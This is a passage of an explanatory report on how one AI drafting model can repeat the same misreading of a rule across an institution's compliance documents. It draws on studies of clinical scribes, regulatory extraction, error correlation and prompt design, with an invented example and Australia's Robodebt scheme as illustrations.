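# Correlated errors when one AI model drafts an institution's compliance documents

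## What does it mean for an institution's documents to fail together?

A compliance document is a record that an institution must write to show that it follows a rule. Banks, hospitals, auditors and public agencies produce thousands of them. Traditionally, many employees wrote these documents separately, each relying on their own reading of the rule and the case. Now a single large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text, can write the first draft of every one. If the model gets a rule wrong, the same mistake can appear wherever that rule applies. Such errors are correlated, which means they occur together more often than independent errors would.

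Four kinds of document show what is at stake. The first is the suspicious activity report, which a US bank sends to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, when it suspects that a customer is laundering money or evading the reporting rules. Under *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the bank must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more within 30 calendar days of "initial detection" of the facts. An investigator at the bank writes the narrative, and FinCEN, law enforcement and bank examiners read it. The customer must never learn that the report exists, so the person best placed to correct a mistake cannot do so. According to guidance for examiners from the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, these reports have helped to start or supplement major investigations, and a bank that fails to file properly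 may break the law. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) puts the number of reports for fiscal year 2024 at 4.7 million.

A security audit report records whether an organisation's controls work, for instance whether it cancels the passwords of people who leave. Internal auditors or an outside firm write it, and managers, customers and regulators rely on it without repeating the tests. If the report is wrong, they may believe that a broken control works. A doctor or nurse writes a clinical note, and its most important reader is the next clinician. If the note leaves out a drug allergy, that clinician may prescribe the drug.

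Technical or compliance staff open an incident ticket when something goes wrong, such as a leak of personal data, and its dates determine whether the institution met its legal deadlines. Ireland's Data Protection Commission examined such dates in its *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company (‘TIC’)*, a single case in which people made all the mistakes. An outside contractor received a report of a privacy bug on 26 December 2018 and passed its assessment to Twitter Inc. on 29 December. Twitter Inc. recognised a potential data breach on 3 January and opened a ticket on 4 January, but staff forgot to add the data protection officer to it. The Irish company that was legally responsible learned of the breach on 7 January and notified the Commission the next day. EU law allows 72 hours. The Commission held that the company should have known by 3 January at the latest, and faulted its records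 for not explaining the delay. It fined the company €450,000, and a Dublin court upheld the fine in 2021, according to the Commission's *Confirmation of Fine* (2021).

### From case file to signature

*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for drafting suspicious activity reports. Software first turns the raw alert (transactions, account data, customer identifiers) into a structured summary and masks the sensitive parts. Classifiers rank the likely types of crime, and specialised modules then look for warning signs, such as unusual payment volumes or locations. A language model writes the narrative from these findings. Another module checks the draft against the data and the rules, and a human investigator reviews and edits it.

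Simpler installations have the same basic structure. The model receives the case file, a prompt containing standing instructions, and a template that sets the headings and fields. In many systems, software also looks up the relevant rules in a library and adds those passages to the model's input. The model produces a draft, and a person signs it. Here, "drafting model" means the language model together with its prompt, template and reference material, because a mistake in any of these can end up in the draft.

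The documents share everything except the case file and sometimes the signatory. In Naik and colleagues' system, they also share a store of earlier narratives and an automatic checker, which consults the same "regulatory memory" as the rest of the system. If that memory held an outdated rule, the draft and the check could well both be wrong. This is an inference from the design, and Naik and colleagues did not test it. Six experienced investigators gave the drafts an average of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness, but an average cannot show whether the drafts had gaps in the same places.

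Institutions want such a system partly because it makes their documents consistent. Naik and colleagues complain that the quality of hand-written narratives varies with the investigator's experience and workload. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) lists narratives that match regulators' expectations among the benefits of drafting with retrieved rules, though it says human review is still necessary. The complaint is fair, since someone who reads a thousand reports is better off if they all follow one pattern. But a system that drafts them all the same way also repeats its errors across them.

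### An invented institution

In a hypothetical example, an institution files 10,000 incident reports a year. The governing rule starts a three-day deadline for notifying the regulator when any employee or contractor learns of the incident. The rule is misread as starting the deadline later, when the compliance team opens a ticket.

Both readings give the same start date for most reports, because employees in this institution tell the compliance team directly and the team opens a ticket at once. Contractors go through their own firms, and days can pass before anyone opens a ticket. A contractor noticed first in 400 of the 10,000 cases. In those 400, a report that follows the misreading gives the wrong start date, and it counts as wrong even if the notice went out on time.

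Formerly 50 authors wrote 200 reports each, and each author's share included 8 of the contractor cases. Now one drafting model writes all 10,000.

The rule is invented, but some real rules are similar. Under *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* in the eCFR, a US hospital is treated as discovering a breach on the first day that any member of its workforce or any agent knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The hospital then has at most 60 days to tell the patients. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a given contractor is an "agent", which depends on the federal common law of agency. Regulators also had to update their October 2000 text on when the 30-day period for suspicious activity reports starts because its wording was ambiguous, according to guidance reposted in BankersOnline's *When Does the 30-Day Time Period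 … Begin?*. The invented rule is stricter than the Irish decision on Twitter, where the regulator settled on the date of the company's own assessment rather than the day the contractor first heard of the bug.

### Random and systematic errors

If one of the 50 authors types 14 March instead of 4 March, that is a random error, and finding it gives no reason to suspect the next report. An author who believes that the ticket starts the deadline makes a systematic error, a wrong interpretation that recurs whenever the same circumstance arises. This report calls such an error a systematic misreading when the drafting model makes it, and calls the circumstance the trigger. In the example, the trigger is a contractor who noticed first. The 400 contractor reports share the misreading and the other 9,600 are unaffected, so a reviewer could read several of those 9,600 in a row and find nothing wrong.

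Two errors are independent if learning that one document is wrong leaves the probability that the other is wrong unchanged. Error correlation, written ρ, measures the departure from independence. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always occur together. If two documents have probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

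*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to two models that judge the same false claim, but the algebra holds for any two things that can each be right or wrong. Suppose each of two documents has a 10% chance of error. If the errors are independent, both documents are wrong 1% of the time. If ρ is 0.5, the figure is 5.5%, and if ρ is 1, it is 10%. Each document's error rate is 10% in all three cases, so an institution cannot work out ρ from its documents' individual error rates alone. Correlation changes how widely the yearly number of wrong documents varies, while the average can stay the same.

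The word "independent" causes confusion in the literature because two authors who share nothing may still fail on the same cases when those cases are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-examines the answers of 72 language models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Earlier work had found that the models agreed far more than their accuracy alone would predict. Allowing for the difficulty of each question removed much of this excess agreement, and for some pairs of models made it slightly negative. The paper also proves that a sufficiently flexible account of the cases can make any pattern of joint errors look independent. A figure for ρ therefore means little without the baseline used to calculate it.

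The natural baseline for the invented institution is 50 people who each interpret the rule alone. This assumption favors the people, because real colleagues attend the same training sessions and may share misreadings. Before anyone checks, the institution does not know whether its drafting model misreads the rule. The errors in all 400 contractor reports are correlated in the sense that they depend on that one unknown fact. Once someone checks, little uncertainty remains about whether the model misreads the rule.

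A second experiment by Jo and colleagues is more worrying for such an institution. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, they could no longer distinguish the correlation among them from noise, because questions that all of these models got wrong looked like hard questions. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. An institution whose documents all come from one drafting model is in a similar position, because it has no reports from a different author that would make the shared errors noticeable.

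### Three scales

Research on shared errors covers three easily confused situations. The one considered here is a single model used within a single institution. Nobody appears to have measured shared errors in this situation directly, which would require a large set of one institution's documents with every error marked. The nearest figures come from copies of one model answering the same questions. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of same-model forecasters on 50 questions had a correlation of about 0.68. Ten copies carried as much information as roughly 1.4 independent forecasters (the "effective number"). This is strong evidence that copies of a model fail together on the same question, but weaker evidence about the 400 contractor reports, which describe different incidents and have only the trigger in common.

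Most of the theory is about many institutions using the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modeled this mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, and "monoculture" now describes any state in which many decisions or documents depend on the same model or on very similar ones. In the paper, two firms each hire one person, and each can rank the candidates itself or use a common algorithm that is more accurate. Both may rationally choose the algorithm and yet together hire worse people than if they had ranked candidates independently. The firm that hires second must take the algorithm's runner-up, whereas an independent ranking would have given it a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Bommasani and colleagues introduced outcome homogenization in 2022 as a measure of how far systems with shared components exclude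 the same individuals.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the alarm about shared algorithms is overdone. Their main reply to the worry about exclusion is that the number of jobs is fixed, so a shared algorithm leaves as many people without work as a variety of algorithms would. This reply doesn't apply to compliance documents, because the number of wrong reports in a year isn't fixed and all 400 can be wrong at once. They also argue that faults are easier to find and remove when every outcome traces back to one algorithm, and this does apply. The invented institution can fix every future report by correcting one prompt, whereas before it had to retrain up to 50 people, though the reports already on file stay wrong.

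Financial supervisors also worry about this wider scale. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, finds in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that banks are moving quickly to use AI in document automation and internal controls. In October 2025, it had described dependence on outside AI suppliers as particularly hard to monitor, partly for lack of data. A bank can search its own files for a repeated mistake, but not its competitors' files.

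Different models can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guesses. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) ran a test closer to compliance work, putting 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. These models answered from memory, whereas many drafting systems supply the text of the rule, so the 87% figure may overstate the overlap in practice. The overlap still matters to a bank that hopes to check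 one model with another because, as *Scaling Sameness* (Gradient Institute, 2026) points out, two systems with the same blind spot will agree, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

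## Has this already happened?

There seems to be no public case in which a bank, hospital or auditor discovered that its drafting model had misread a rule and then counted the files affected. Institutions have repeated one mistake across hundreds of thousands of documents, but the evidence for this comes from older software. Language models that draft official records also repeat the same kinds of mistake, though the evidence comes mostly from tests.

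### A precedent without a language model

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how one misinterpretation can affect many cases. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. A person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only a total for the year. The software divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported, and they did not produce evidence to explain the difference, the government claimed a debt.

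Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and drew a benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The software spreads the year's total of A$13,000 evenly, which puts A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The person then appears to have hidden income. Averaging changes nothing for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, so anyone who tested the calculation on people with steady jobs would have found it accurate. Uneven income triggered the error, just as a contractor who notices first triggers the one in the invented institution.

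In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that its Robodebt scheme could not lawfully base a debt on averaged income alone, and in 2020 it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts worth A$721 million. In 2023 a Royal Commission traced doubts about the legality of averaging to advice that government lawyers gave in 2014, before the scheme began.

Unlike a drafting model, the Robodebt software applied a formula that officials had chosen, and it did so identically each time. Its errors were also much easier to discover, though the scheme still ran for about four years. Every debt produced a letter to someone who had a reason to object and often knew their own income better than the government did. By contrast, a customer named in a suspicious activity report gets no letter, and few patients compare their clinical notes with what they told the doctor.

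### Three scribes and 142 consultations

The most detailed evidence on drafting models comes from medicine. An ambient scribe is software that turns the audio of a consultation into a draft clinical note, which the clinician then signs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations were 57 recordings of UK primary care, with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 outpatient encounters from a US collection, and 40 scenarios written by the researchers. None involved a real patient. The researchers replayed audio to Products B and C and gave Product A transcripts. Product A wrote each note in two styles, so it supplied half of the notes.

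A language model checked every note for errors twelve times. On eleven passes it looked for one known type of failure, and on the last it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled their disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The rate was 21.3% for product A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C, but the products received the consultations in different ways, and Fox and colleagues decline to rank them.

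Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which findings had survived. One, a co-author, upheld 20 of 21 surviving findings, and the other, who had no part in the study, upheld 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be genuine errors, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The clinicians may accept most proposed errors they are shown, or the models may have been too strict in rejecting candidates.

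The measured error rate depends heavily on how strictly errors are counted. In the first review, the refuting models kept only errors that survived a determined attempt to excuse them. Fox and colleagues then had one of those models review the candidate errors in 115 of the notes again, keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A hospital that hears "31%" from one supplier and "5%" from another therefore learns little until it knows how each counted errors.

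The design also made some errors more likely than they would be in a hospital. The scribes had no patient record, and when a name was inaudible or nobody stated the patient's sex, they sometimes invented the missing detail. In one note the patient is called Gemzar, the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. A hospital system would normally fill in the name, sex and date. Without the invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%.

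### The same kinds of error, again and again

Products B and C made the same error on telephone consultations, where the clinician cannot examine anyone. Both wrote physical examinations into the note. In one of these consultations, the clinician says aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot. Product C's note still has an examination section describing the patient's rash. The next clinician to read it would assume that a colleague had seen the rash.

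These were the five largest groups of failures:

| Failure | Products | Consultations | Findings | Distinct errors (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medication missing or wrong | A, B, C | 33 | 111 | 47 |
| Patient's name or sex invented | A, B, C | 34 | 93 | 49 |
| Spoken diagnosis missing from the note | A | 22 | 53 | 32 |
| "Yesterday" and similar turned into a calendar date | B, C | 17 | 44 | 20 |
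| Examination recorded where none took place | B, C | 10 | 42 | 13 |

The last column is smaller than the one before it because several passes could find the same error. The 618 findings in the whole census represent roughly 265 distinct errors, although another way of grouping them gives between 352 and 529.

The missing diagnosis comes closest to a systematic misreading. A clinician tells the patient that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis, and the note includes the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. Product A left out the diagnosis in 22 consultations and in both of its note styles, while the other two products had no findings of this kind. Fox and colleagues attribute the omission to the format of product A's notes. If they are right, a clinic that used only product A would have the gap throughout its files and no other product's notes to compare them with.

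The census does not show how often a given circumstance leads to a given error. Products B and C invented examinations in ten remote consultations, but the collection does not label which of the others were remote. If there were only ten remote consultations in all, these products invent an examination on nearly every call, but if there were fifty, they do so on a minority. The difference matters a great deal to a clinic that does half its work by telephone. The rate of missing diagnoses cannot be calculated either, because the published results do not include the number of consultations in which a clinician stated a diagnosis.

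The census does allow a rough estimate of a different correlation, between notes that different products (or product A's two styles) wrote about the same consultation. If all the notes on a consultation always failed or succeeded together, the study would in effect contain 142 notes instead of 565, and its margin of error would be about twice as wide as for independent notes. The margin that allows for shared consultations is only about an eighth wider, which implies an error correlation of about 0.08. That is very low next to the 0.68 for copies of one model forecasting the same questions. But the estimate counts two notes as failing together if each contains any failure, even if one has the wrong allergy and the other the wrong date. A hospital also can't use it to judge whether one product makes the same error for different patients.

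The products sometimes failed in the same way. Fox and colleagues sorted the findings into eleven broad families and found 330 combinations of a consultation and a family in which at least one product had failed. In 45 of these, two or more products had failed. The study does not estimate how often this would happen by chance, so the figure shows only that different products can share a type of failure on the same case. In one consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb spica (a splint that keeps the thumb still) but immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Two products recorded that the thumb splint had been applied.

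Some of these errors would do more harm in other compliance documents than they do in a clinic. When a patient said that the pain "started yesterday", product C printed 9 August 2026, because that was the day before the researchers ran the recording. The models that checked the findings rated only 2 of the 44 invented dates as highly important, which is reasonable when the complaint is a sore stomach. But a deadline can depend on the date in an incident ticket, and a drafting model that turned "last week" into a specific date would make the record look more precise than what was reported. All three scribes also recorded planned tests as already done, and a security audit report with the same error would certify a control that nobody had tested. No one has shown that models make these errors when drafting tickets or audit reports, but the census gives auditors a good idea of where to look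 first.

### What the census cannot say about hospitals

The researchers ran the products themselves, so the census doesn't measure how many of these errors a clinician would have removed before signing. (This report covers experiments on reviewers in other settings later.) The census also has no clinician-written notes on the same consultations for comparison. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper about using models to check notes, compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. That audit used a different standard from the census, so its 100% isn't comparable with the census's 31.3%.

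Fox and colleagues review some evidence from real use. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, physicians examined 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported an accidental omission in 18% of them. The census, which counted in the same way, found an omission in 15.4%. The agreement is encouraging, but the methods differ so much that it may be luck. Fox and colleagues also cite an evaluation of four scribes in the acute services of an English hospital trust, where accuracy varied with the clinical workflow rather than with the product. This could be because particular circumstances lead to particular errors or because some workflows are harder to document, and an accuracy figure for each workflow cannot separate the two explanations.

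### Banks and the volume of reports

Suspicious activity reports are closer to the invented institution's documents, but the evidence about them is much thinner. Australian banks file suspicious matter reports, the local equivalent, with AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency and anti-money-laundering regulator. AUSTRAC officials have met several banks to urge more careful use of AI, and reportedly reprimanded one major bank in private, according to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity*. Its account of the meetings relies on unnamed industry sources. According to the same article, banks have used machine learning to flag transactions for years, but their shift to large language models sped up only in the past two years, as they tried to cut costs.

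AUSTRAC's deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, said the agency did not want a flood of "low-quality" reports that are full of data but have little intelligence value, and warned that banks might be filing large numbers simply to avoid penalties. *Cost to small business* (2026), a briefing that AUSTRAC prepared for a parliamentary hearing in February 2026 and released under freedom of information law in November, includes an offer to reduce the number of reports that contribute little to intelligence, as part of the government's drive for productivity. The offer does not mention AI, and banks had a motive to file too many reports long before they had language models.

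Neither document describes one mistake appearing in many reports, so AUSTRAC's warning is weak evidence for correlated errors. It is more relevant to how long such errors might last. Miller worries that more data brings more noise. If drafting takes less work and banks file more reports, the analysts who receive them will probably give each one less attention. Those analysts are the only readers outside a bank who see enough of its reports to notice a recurring phrase or misreading.

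Shared text can also be proper, as an example in the same briefing shows. In January 2026 AUSTRAC published starter kits for small businesses new to the money-laundering rules, such as law firms, estate agents and jewellers. Each business adapts a ready-made compliance programme instead of writing its own. The agency expects this to cut the initial cost for a very small business from A$4,460 to around A$1,300, of which A$800 pays for adjusting the programme and assigning responsibilities to staff. Thousands of programmes could have nearly the same wording, which is the purpose of the kits. If a kit contained a mistake, every business that relied on that passage would have the same mistake in its programme.

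In this arrangement, the regulator that interprets the rules also wrote the shared text and has promised to keep it up to date, a safeguard that a bank's drafting model may lack. The regulator can't correct old copies in firms' files, but it can publish a correction to everyone at once. Reports with identical wording therefore have a common origin, but they aren't necessarily wrong. To find out whether they are, someone has to compare the shared passage with the rule and the individual facts with the case.

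### Why few cases may come to light

If a drafting model had spoiled thousands of documents, the public might learn of it from listed companies' filings, since US securities law requires these companies to tell investors about important events. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that draws on news reports. They could connect 307 of 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and 2026 to a total of 21 US-listed companies. For each of these incidents, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the following twelve months.

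Four of the 307 incidents were identifiable in the filings. For another three, the company disclosed a directly related legal consequence, such as an investigation, without identifying the incident. The other 300 had no substantive disclosure. Companies wrote about AI risk in general terms for 278 of the incidents, but the language matched both the technology and the kind of harm for only 84. Searching 24 months of filings instead of 12 did not change the result. Of the 42 most severe incidents, 40 had no substantive disclosure.

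The incidents that companies disclosed in their filings mostly involved large sums or formal legal proceedings. Zillow, the property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its self-driving car business. This is expected, because a company has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and most incidents may fall below that threshold. Twitter's €450,000 fine for notifying a breach late was well under 1% of either sum. Chincholikar and Chawla say that not disclosing an incident does not imply that a company broke the law.

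The 1.3% figure can't be applied directly to compliance documents. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, so the sample contains little about banks and hospitals. More importantly, every incident had already attracted enough attention to enter a public catalogue. Chincholikar and Chawla note that the catalogue does not systematically cover internal failures or those that companies resolve quietly. The invented institution's 400 misdated reports would be missing from it, because no journalist would hear of them unless the regulator or an employee spoke up, and the institution itself might not know about them.

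Other reporting duties would catch some cases. US securities rules require companies to report material cybersecurity incidents, but no comparable duty covered AI incidents during the years of the study. The EU's AI Act introduces a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but that category may well exclude a tool that drafts paperwork. A misreading is also hard to recognise as an "incident", because it has no obvious start, nothing stops working, and each wrong document may look like an ordinary slip by whoever signed it.

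According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England's guidance tells organisations that adopt an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's error and omission rates and to keep auditing their own clinical documentation. Such audits could reveal a repeated misreading in real files for the first time. But if auditors record only the percentage of notes with an error, a hospital could learn that 5% of its notes are wrong without learning that nearly all of them came from telephone calls.

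## Why does a model repeat the same misreading?

A model repeats a misreading because something that shapes its drafts stays the same from one document to the next. This may be the language model, the prompt, the rule text the model is given or the earlier documents it imitates. An institution needs to know which one causes the misreading, because installing a newer model leaves the other three unchanged.

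### Five ways to get a rule wrong

In *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) sort the errors that models make with regulatory text into five types. Each type changes one detail of a requirement and leaves the rest intact, so the result still looks plausible. The second column gives examples from their work on hydrogen storage, and the third applies the same types to the invented institution's three-day deadline. The last column gives the share of details that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, got wrong.

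| Type | Hydrogen storage | Invented rule | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 70 MPa becomes 75 MPa | Three days become five | 30% |
| Unit | 70 MPa becomes 70 bar | Three days become three working days | 34% |
| Scope | "Stationary storage" becomes "all storage systems" | All incidents become data breaches only | 24% |
| Level | Operators "shall" hold a certificate becomes "should" | "Must notify" becomes "should notify" | 27% |
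| Condition | "When pressure > 50 MPa" disappears | The deadline starts with the ticket, not with anyone's knowledge | 26% |

The invented institution's misreading is a condition error, because it changes the event that starts the deadline. It would be a scope error if the drafting model had assumed that only employees' knowledge counts. Either misreading could give wrong dates in the same 400 contractor reports, so the institution might not be able to tell from the list of wrong reports which misreading it has to correct.

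Liu and colleagues gave models between one and fifteen regulatory documents and a question about compliance, then compared the requirements the models extracted with experts' annotations. Qwen2.5-7B got 28% of all details wrong. The larger Qwen2.5-72B got 14% wrong, GPT-4o 16% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 18%. Qwen2.5-7B's error rate rose from 22% on the shortest inputs to 36% on the longest. All these models date from 2024, and current ones probably do better.

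The rates for scope and condition may be too low because the scoring automatically accepted an answer if enough of its words matched the correct clause. A twenty-word clause missing only the word "contractor" would have passed.

A 26% error rate could mean that the model gets one clause in four wrong at random or that it always fails on the same kind of clause. One of Liu and colleagues' examples suggests what might trigger a repeated error. They asked whether a hydrogen facility operating at 75 MPa complied with the rules, and the model replied that the pressure must not exceed 75 MPa, although the standard sets the limit at 70. The model had copied the facility's figure from the question, and if it did so every time, it would judge every facility compliant. A model drafting incident reports could similarly use the wrong date if the ticket date were the most prominent one in the case file.

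### The same weights

A language model's weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input. They do not change while an institution uses the model, so in every case the model applies whatever it learned about a rule during training.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests models on 115 questions about German provisions that parliament amended after the models' training data ended. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction by email in February 2025. The law required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since then. Without access to the current text, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the questions, and its legal reasoning was fully correct on none. It never declined to answer. Since many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, random guessing would have scored close to 50%. One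 would expect a lower score from a model that applies the old rule fairly regularly instead of guessing.

A newer model may make the opposite error and apply an amended law to events that predate the amendment. Prior and colleagues wrote another 113 questions in which an older version of the law governs the case. In one, a police officer orders a blood test in March 2017 without asking an available judge, five months before an amendment made this lawful. GPT-5.2 reached the right outcome on about half of these questions. An institution that updates its model might therefore find that its reports on last year's incidents apply today's rule, which would matter whenever it files late or audits a past year.

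GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 answered different questions, so the comparison doesn't show what changed with the update. Prior and colleagues also describe their evidence for a bias towards newer law as mixed. Nobody seems to have compared the errors in one institution's documents before and after it changed models. Kim and colleagues found that different models' wrong answers overlap, which suggests that some errors would survive the change. Even changing suppliers may not help. Barry's *AI Plays Telephone With Your Workplace Documents* quotes a software executive who warns that switching products solves nothing if the fault lies in the underlying model.

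Supplying the right text worked better. Prior and colleagues built a system that took the date from each question and gave the model only the relevant provisions in force on that date. GPT-5.1 then reached the right outcome on 83% of the questions about recent amendments, and GPT-5.2 on 73% of those about older law. The reasoning was fully correct only about half the time, so a document with the right conclusion could still cite the wrong grounds.

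### How often do wrong answers coincide?

Models usually choose each word with some randomness, so a model with fixed weights can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how much the wrong answers vary. Eight model configurations each answered 1,171 questions eight times, giving 74,944 samples. The main comparison used two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 billion and 32 billion weights. Each can answer directly or write out a chain of reasoning first, using the same weights, so differences between the two modes can't come from different training.

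Althoubi's collision index is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn at random from those the model gave, are identical. If a model gives *n* wrong answers to a question, and *n*ₐ of them are the particular answer *a*, then

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose a model answers eight times and is wrong six times. Four of the wrong answers are 12, one is 15 and one is 20. The index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4. It would be 1 if all six were the same and 0 if they all differed. These are five of the ten comparisons:

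| Test | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, ten options) | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 |

On a four-option test, a model that picked among the three wrong options at random would have an index of about 0.33. Qwen3's index was well above this even with reasoning off, and reasoning raised it in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the model more accurate, which could have raised the index if the questions it still got wrong were harder ones with one tempting wrong answer. To check this, Althoubi repeated the comparisons using only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The index still rose in all nine comparisons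 that had enough questions.

Reasoning also made errors much rarer. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of questions that the model answered correctly on fewer than half of its attempts fell from 37% without reasoning to 14% with it. The two effects roughly cancelled for majority voting, which means asking the model several times and keeping the most common answer. On MATH-500, voting achieved about a quarter of the improvement still available, with or without reasoning.

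An institution would probably still benefit from turning reasoning on, because it would get fewer wrong documents, even if the remaining errors are more alike. But asking the same drafting model five times about each contractor case would give it little protection. A majority vote would remove a slip that occurs on one attempt in five, but it would confirm a misreading that occurs on four in five, or a self-consistent error, which is a wrong answer that the model gives on every attempt.

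Althoubi uses only short questions with one right answer, as do most measurements in this field. An incident report contains many statements, several of which could be correct in more than one form, and no one has calculated a collision index for such documents. The index and the correlation of 0.68 between copies of one forecasting model both describe repeated attempts at the same question, not 400 reports on different events.

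### The same prompt

If the prompt wrongly defines the deadline as starting when the compliance team opens a ticket, the drafting model receives that error with every case. A template can have a similar effect without stating anything false. If a form has a field for "date ticket opened" but none for "date first noticed", it may lead the model to calculate the deadline from the ticket date. Fox and colleagues suspected a cause of this kind when one medical scribe kept leaving out spoken diagnoses.

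*From Regulation to Implementation* (Bücheler, Watson and Richards, 2026) tested how much the prompt matters. One of its two tasks was to write a data protection impact assessment, which EU law requires before an organisation processes personal data in a way that puts people at high risk. Five models each wrote the assessment 20 times from each of four prompts. One prompt left the model to decide which sections to include, another quoted the law, a third summarised it in plain language, and the most detailed listed 21 required items. The second task, a record of the materials in a battery, followed the same design, for a total of 800 outputs.

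They scored consistency by checking whether the same fields appeared in all 20 runs. With the text of the law as the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.51 and GPT-4o scored 0.49. With the list of 21 items, both scored 0.77, and most models' assessments also became more complete. But averaged over all the prompts, the assessments mentioned compliance mechanisms less than half the time, and some models often left out the risk that would remain after the safeguards. A data protection officer who relied on such assessments could repeatedly approve projects without seeing that risk.

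A model that drafts consistently can still leave out the same required items each time. Qwen2.5-7B scored at least 0.90 for consistency with every prompt, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small model from Mistral included more of the required items while varying more from run to run. This difference in completeness may be partly an artefact, because Bücheler and colleagues describe combining the runs for each model and prompt before comparing them with the legal requirements. A model that varied its fields could therefore get credit for an item that appeared in only a few of its 20 documents.

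A model can misread the law the same way each time even when its drafts get a low consistency score, because the score records which fields are present, not whether their contents are right. Suppose a contractor of the invented institution noticed an incident on 11 March and the compliance team opened a ticket on 14 March. One draft might read, "The compliance team identified the incident on 14 March." Another might read, "We became aware of the matter when a ticket was raised on 14 March, and the deadline ran from that date." The drafts share almost no wording, but both count the deadline from 14 March, three days too late. A search for duplicated sentences would miss the repeated error, and a manager might take the varied wording as a sign that someone had thought about each case separately. Asking the drafting model for more varied language would make the error harder to see but no less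 common.

Bücheler and colleagues can't say how often this happens, because they used a few invented scenarios and gave the model the same input on every run. To measure variation in interpretation, someone would have to record which interpretation of the rule appears in each document, across many cases with different facts.

Correcting the prompt fixes this kind of misreading, but the new prompt can introduce another shared error. In the battery task, 98% of the records followed the required file format when the prompt contained only the text of the regulation. With the most detailed prompt, which included annotated rules and a full template, only 5% did. The added instructions caused format errors that someone checking only the content would not notice. Updating the model instead of the prompt leaves the faulty instruction in place. The new model might handle a contradiction between the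 prompt and the rule better, or it might follow the faulty instruction more reliably.

### The same passage

Retrieval is the step that looks up rules for the model. *RegGuard* (Yang, Bian and Tang, 2026) describes a retrieval system at the drug company Roche, which answers compliance questions but does not draft filings. The system collects regulations and internal procedures from shared folders, cuts them into passages and stores them in one searchable index. When an employee asks a question, it finds the passages closest in meaning, ranks them and gives the best ones to a language model. Similar questions will usually retrieve the same passages, so a fault in one passage can affect every answer on that subject.

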